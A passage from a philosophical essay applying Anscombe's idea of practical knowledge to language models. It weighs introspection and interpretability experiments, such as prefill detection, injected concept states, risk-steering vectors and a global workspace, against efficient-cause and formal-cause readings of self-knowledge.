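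Singh and colleagues note that Binder's result is consistent with a model simulating its own forward pass. Suppose a user asks whether the model would recommend a fat whose name begins with "b". The model could run much the same computation as it would to make a recommendation, arrive at "butter" and answer yes. On the efficient-cause reading, this is promising, because what would produce the recommendation also produces the prediction. But the question is hypothetical. Someone who works out what she would order in a restaurant is not yet ordering, and her answer becomes practical knowledge only if it then guides what she does.

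A model's ability to predict an action is also little evidence that it knows the action's purpose, which matters on the formal-cause reading. In a study Lindsey reviews, Laine and colleagues asked models which of two rules they would follow when either could apply. The models did only marginally better than chance.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) got better results after training two models to make choices by weighing features of the options in randomly generated proportions. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to count size twice as much as rent. The models could then report these proportions accurately without looking at their own choices. These reports come closer to answering "Why did you choose that one?", because the proportions describe what the choices depend on. But as Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett's team acknowledges that the models may have stored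 this information about themselves during training. If so, their reports could be accurate without drawing on what the models are doing when they choose.

Lindsey describes a study in which Atticus Wang and colleagues trained a single vector, a list of numbers added to a model's states, to make the model take more risks. The model then also described itself as a risk-taker. This is good evidence that behaviour and self-description can have a common cause. However, a tendency to take risks is more like a trait than an action, and a vector that promotes anything related to risk might produce the description the same way it produces the choices.

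### States that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for common causes of this kind in a model's ordinary states. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these states to the small part of a person's brain activity that she can describe, control and reason with, such as a plan about where to go shopping. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe them as a reportable part of the model's processing in a band of intermediate layers.

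These states help to cause words, but this does not show that the model knows it is in them. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating states that push it to write "love". The model might write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love" only because of the push. Before writing that word, the model need not have registered what it was thinking about.

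A model can also have such a state that doesn't affect its output. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and their states represented aquariums more strongly than when they were told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1, this difference disappeared by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

When Anthropic replaced the model's "Spanish" state with "French", the model named the wrong language but still wrote fluent Spanish. On the efficient-cause reading, this is evidence that the reportable state isn't knowledge that produces the writing, at least when the writing is automatic. The "spider" state is a better candidate because it helped produce the answer "8". But a model that could report "spider" would be reporting something it had used to reach the answer, whereas the formal-cause reading needs a state that represents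 what the model is doing, such as answering the user's question.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the output | What happened to the model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Added "bread" before a prefilled word | Nothing, because the program supplied the word | It disowned the word less often |
| Swapped the stored numbers for the user's message | Nothing, if the answer was complete | It changed its verdict on the prefill |
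| Exchanged "Spanish" for "French" | It stayed in fluent Spanish | It named the wrong language |
| Added a vector trained to produce risky choices | It took more risks | It described itself as a risk-taker |

### Is consulting an earlier state a way of observing oneself?

Suppose researchers showed that a model's account of what it is writing draws on the state that produces the writing. Someone might object that the model's knowledge would still be speculative, because the state was there first and determines whether the account is right, as the heron determines whether the birdwatcher is right. On this view, the model would be observing itself inwardly.

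Singh and colleagues distinguish several views of self-knowledge, which help to answer this objection. One is that an inner sense scans our mental states. Another, which they attribute to Alex Byrne, is that a person answers a question about her own mind by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether she believes the shop is open, she considers whether it is open. We can extend this idea to action. A cook who is asked what she will fry the eggs in can answer by deciding what to fry them in. Her answer comes from the same thinking as her cooking, and she doesn't have to observe that thinking.

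The objection is therefore a problem only if the model has something like an inner sense. Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ordinary computer programs, which use the values in their memory, and "reflective" programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that used the same state to recommend butter and to answer questions about its recommendation could be like an ordinary program.

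This reply also changes the significance of their criticism that there is insufficient evidence that models represent their own internal states. Lindsey's definition of introspection requires such representations too, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not demonstrate them directly. But Anscombe's agent has practical knowledge that she is opening the window, not that she is in a certain mental state. Being able to monitor its own states, even perfectly, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have practical knowledge.

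The reply works less well for the prefill experiments. The model gave its verdict after the word had appeared, and Asvin G. and Lindsey could change the verdict even after the answer was complete. The model was comparing a finished text with an earlier state of its own, as people sometimes do. A woman who finds a strange sentence in her own letter may remember what she meant to say and conclude that somebody else added it. Her knowledge of the forgery is speculative, but her knowledge of what she meant did not come from watching herself write. A defender can say the same about the model only if its earlier state was an intention, and a mere tendency to say "bread" would have led to the same verdict.

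Researchers could also test whether a model is observing itself. For Singh and colleagues, one sign of self-monitoring is that it can break down separately from the process it monitors. Suppose a model is halfway through recommending butter. Researchers let it continue in one copy of the conversation and ask what it is recommending in another. If they can disable its ability to answer while it still recommends butter as well as before, its account is like the thoughts of Wittgenstein's leaves. If the recommendation also gets worse, the account and the writing probably depend on the same state. The Spanish passage resembles the first case, because the model kept writing fluently while its account was wrong.

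Even a model that knew in this way what it was recommending would have to read its text to know which word the program had drawn. If the program drew "margarine", a model relying only on its earlier state would report that it had written "butter". It could still know, without reading the new word, that it was recommending something to fry an egg in, because that would be true of either word.
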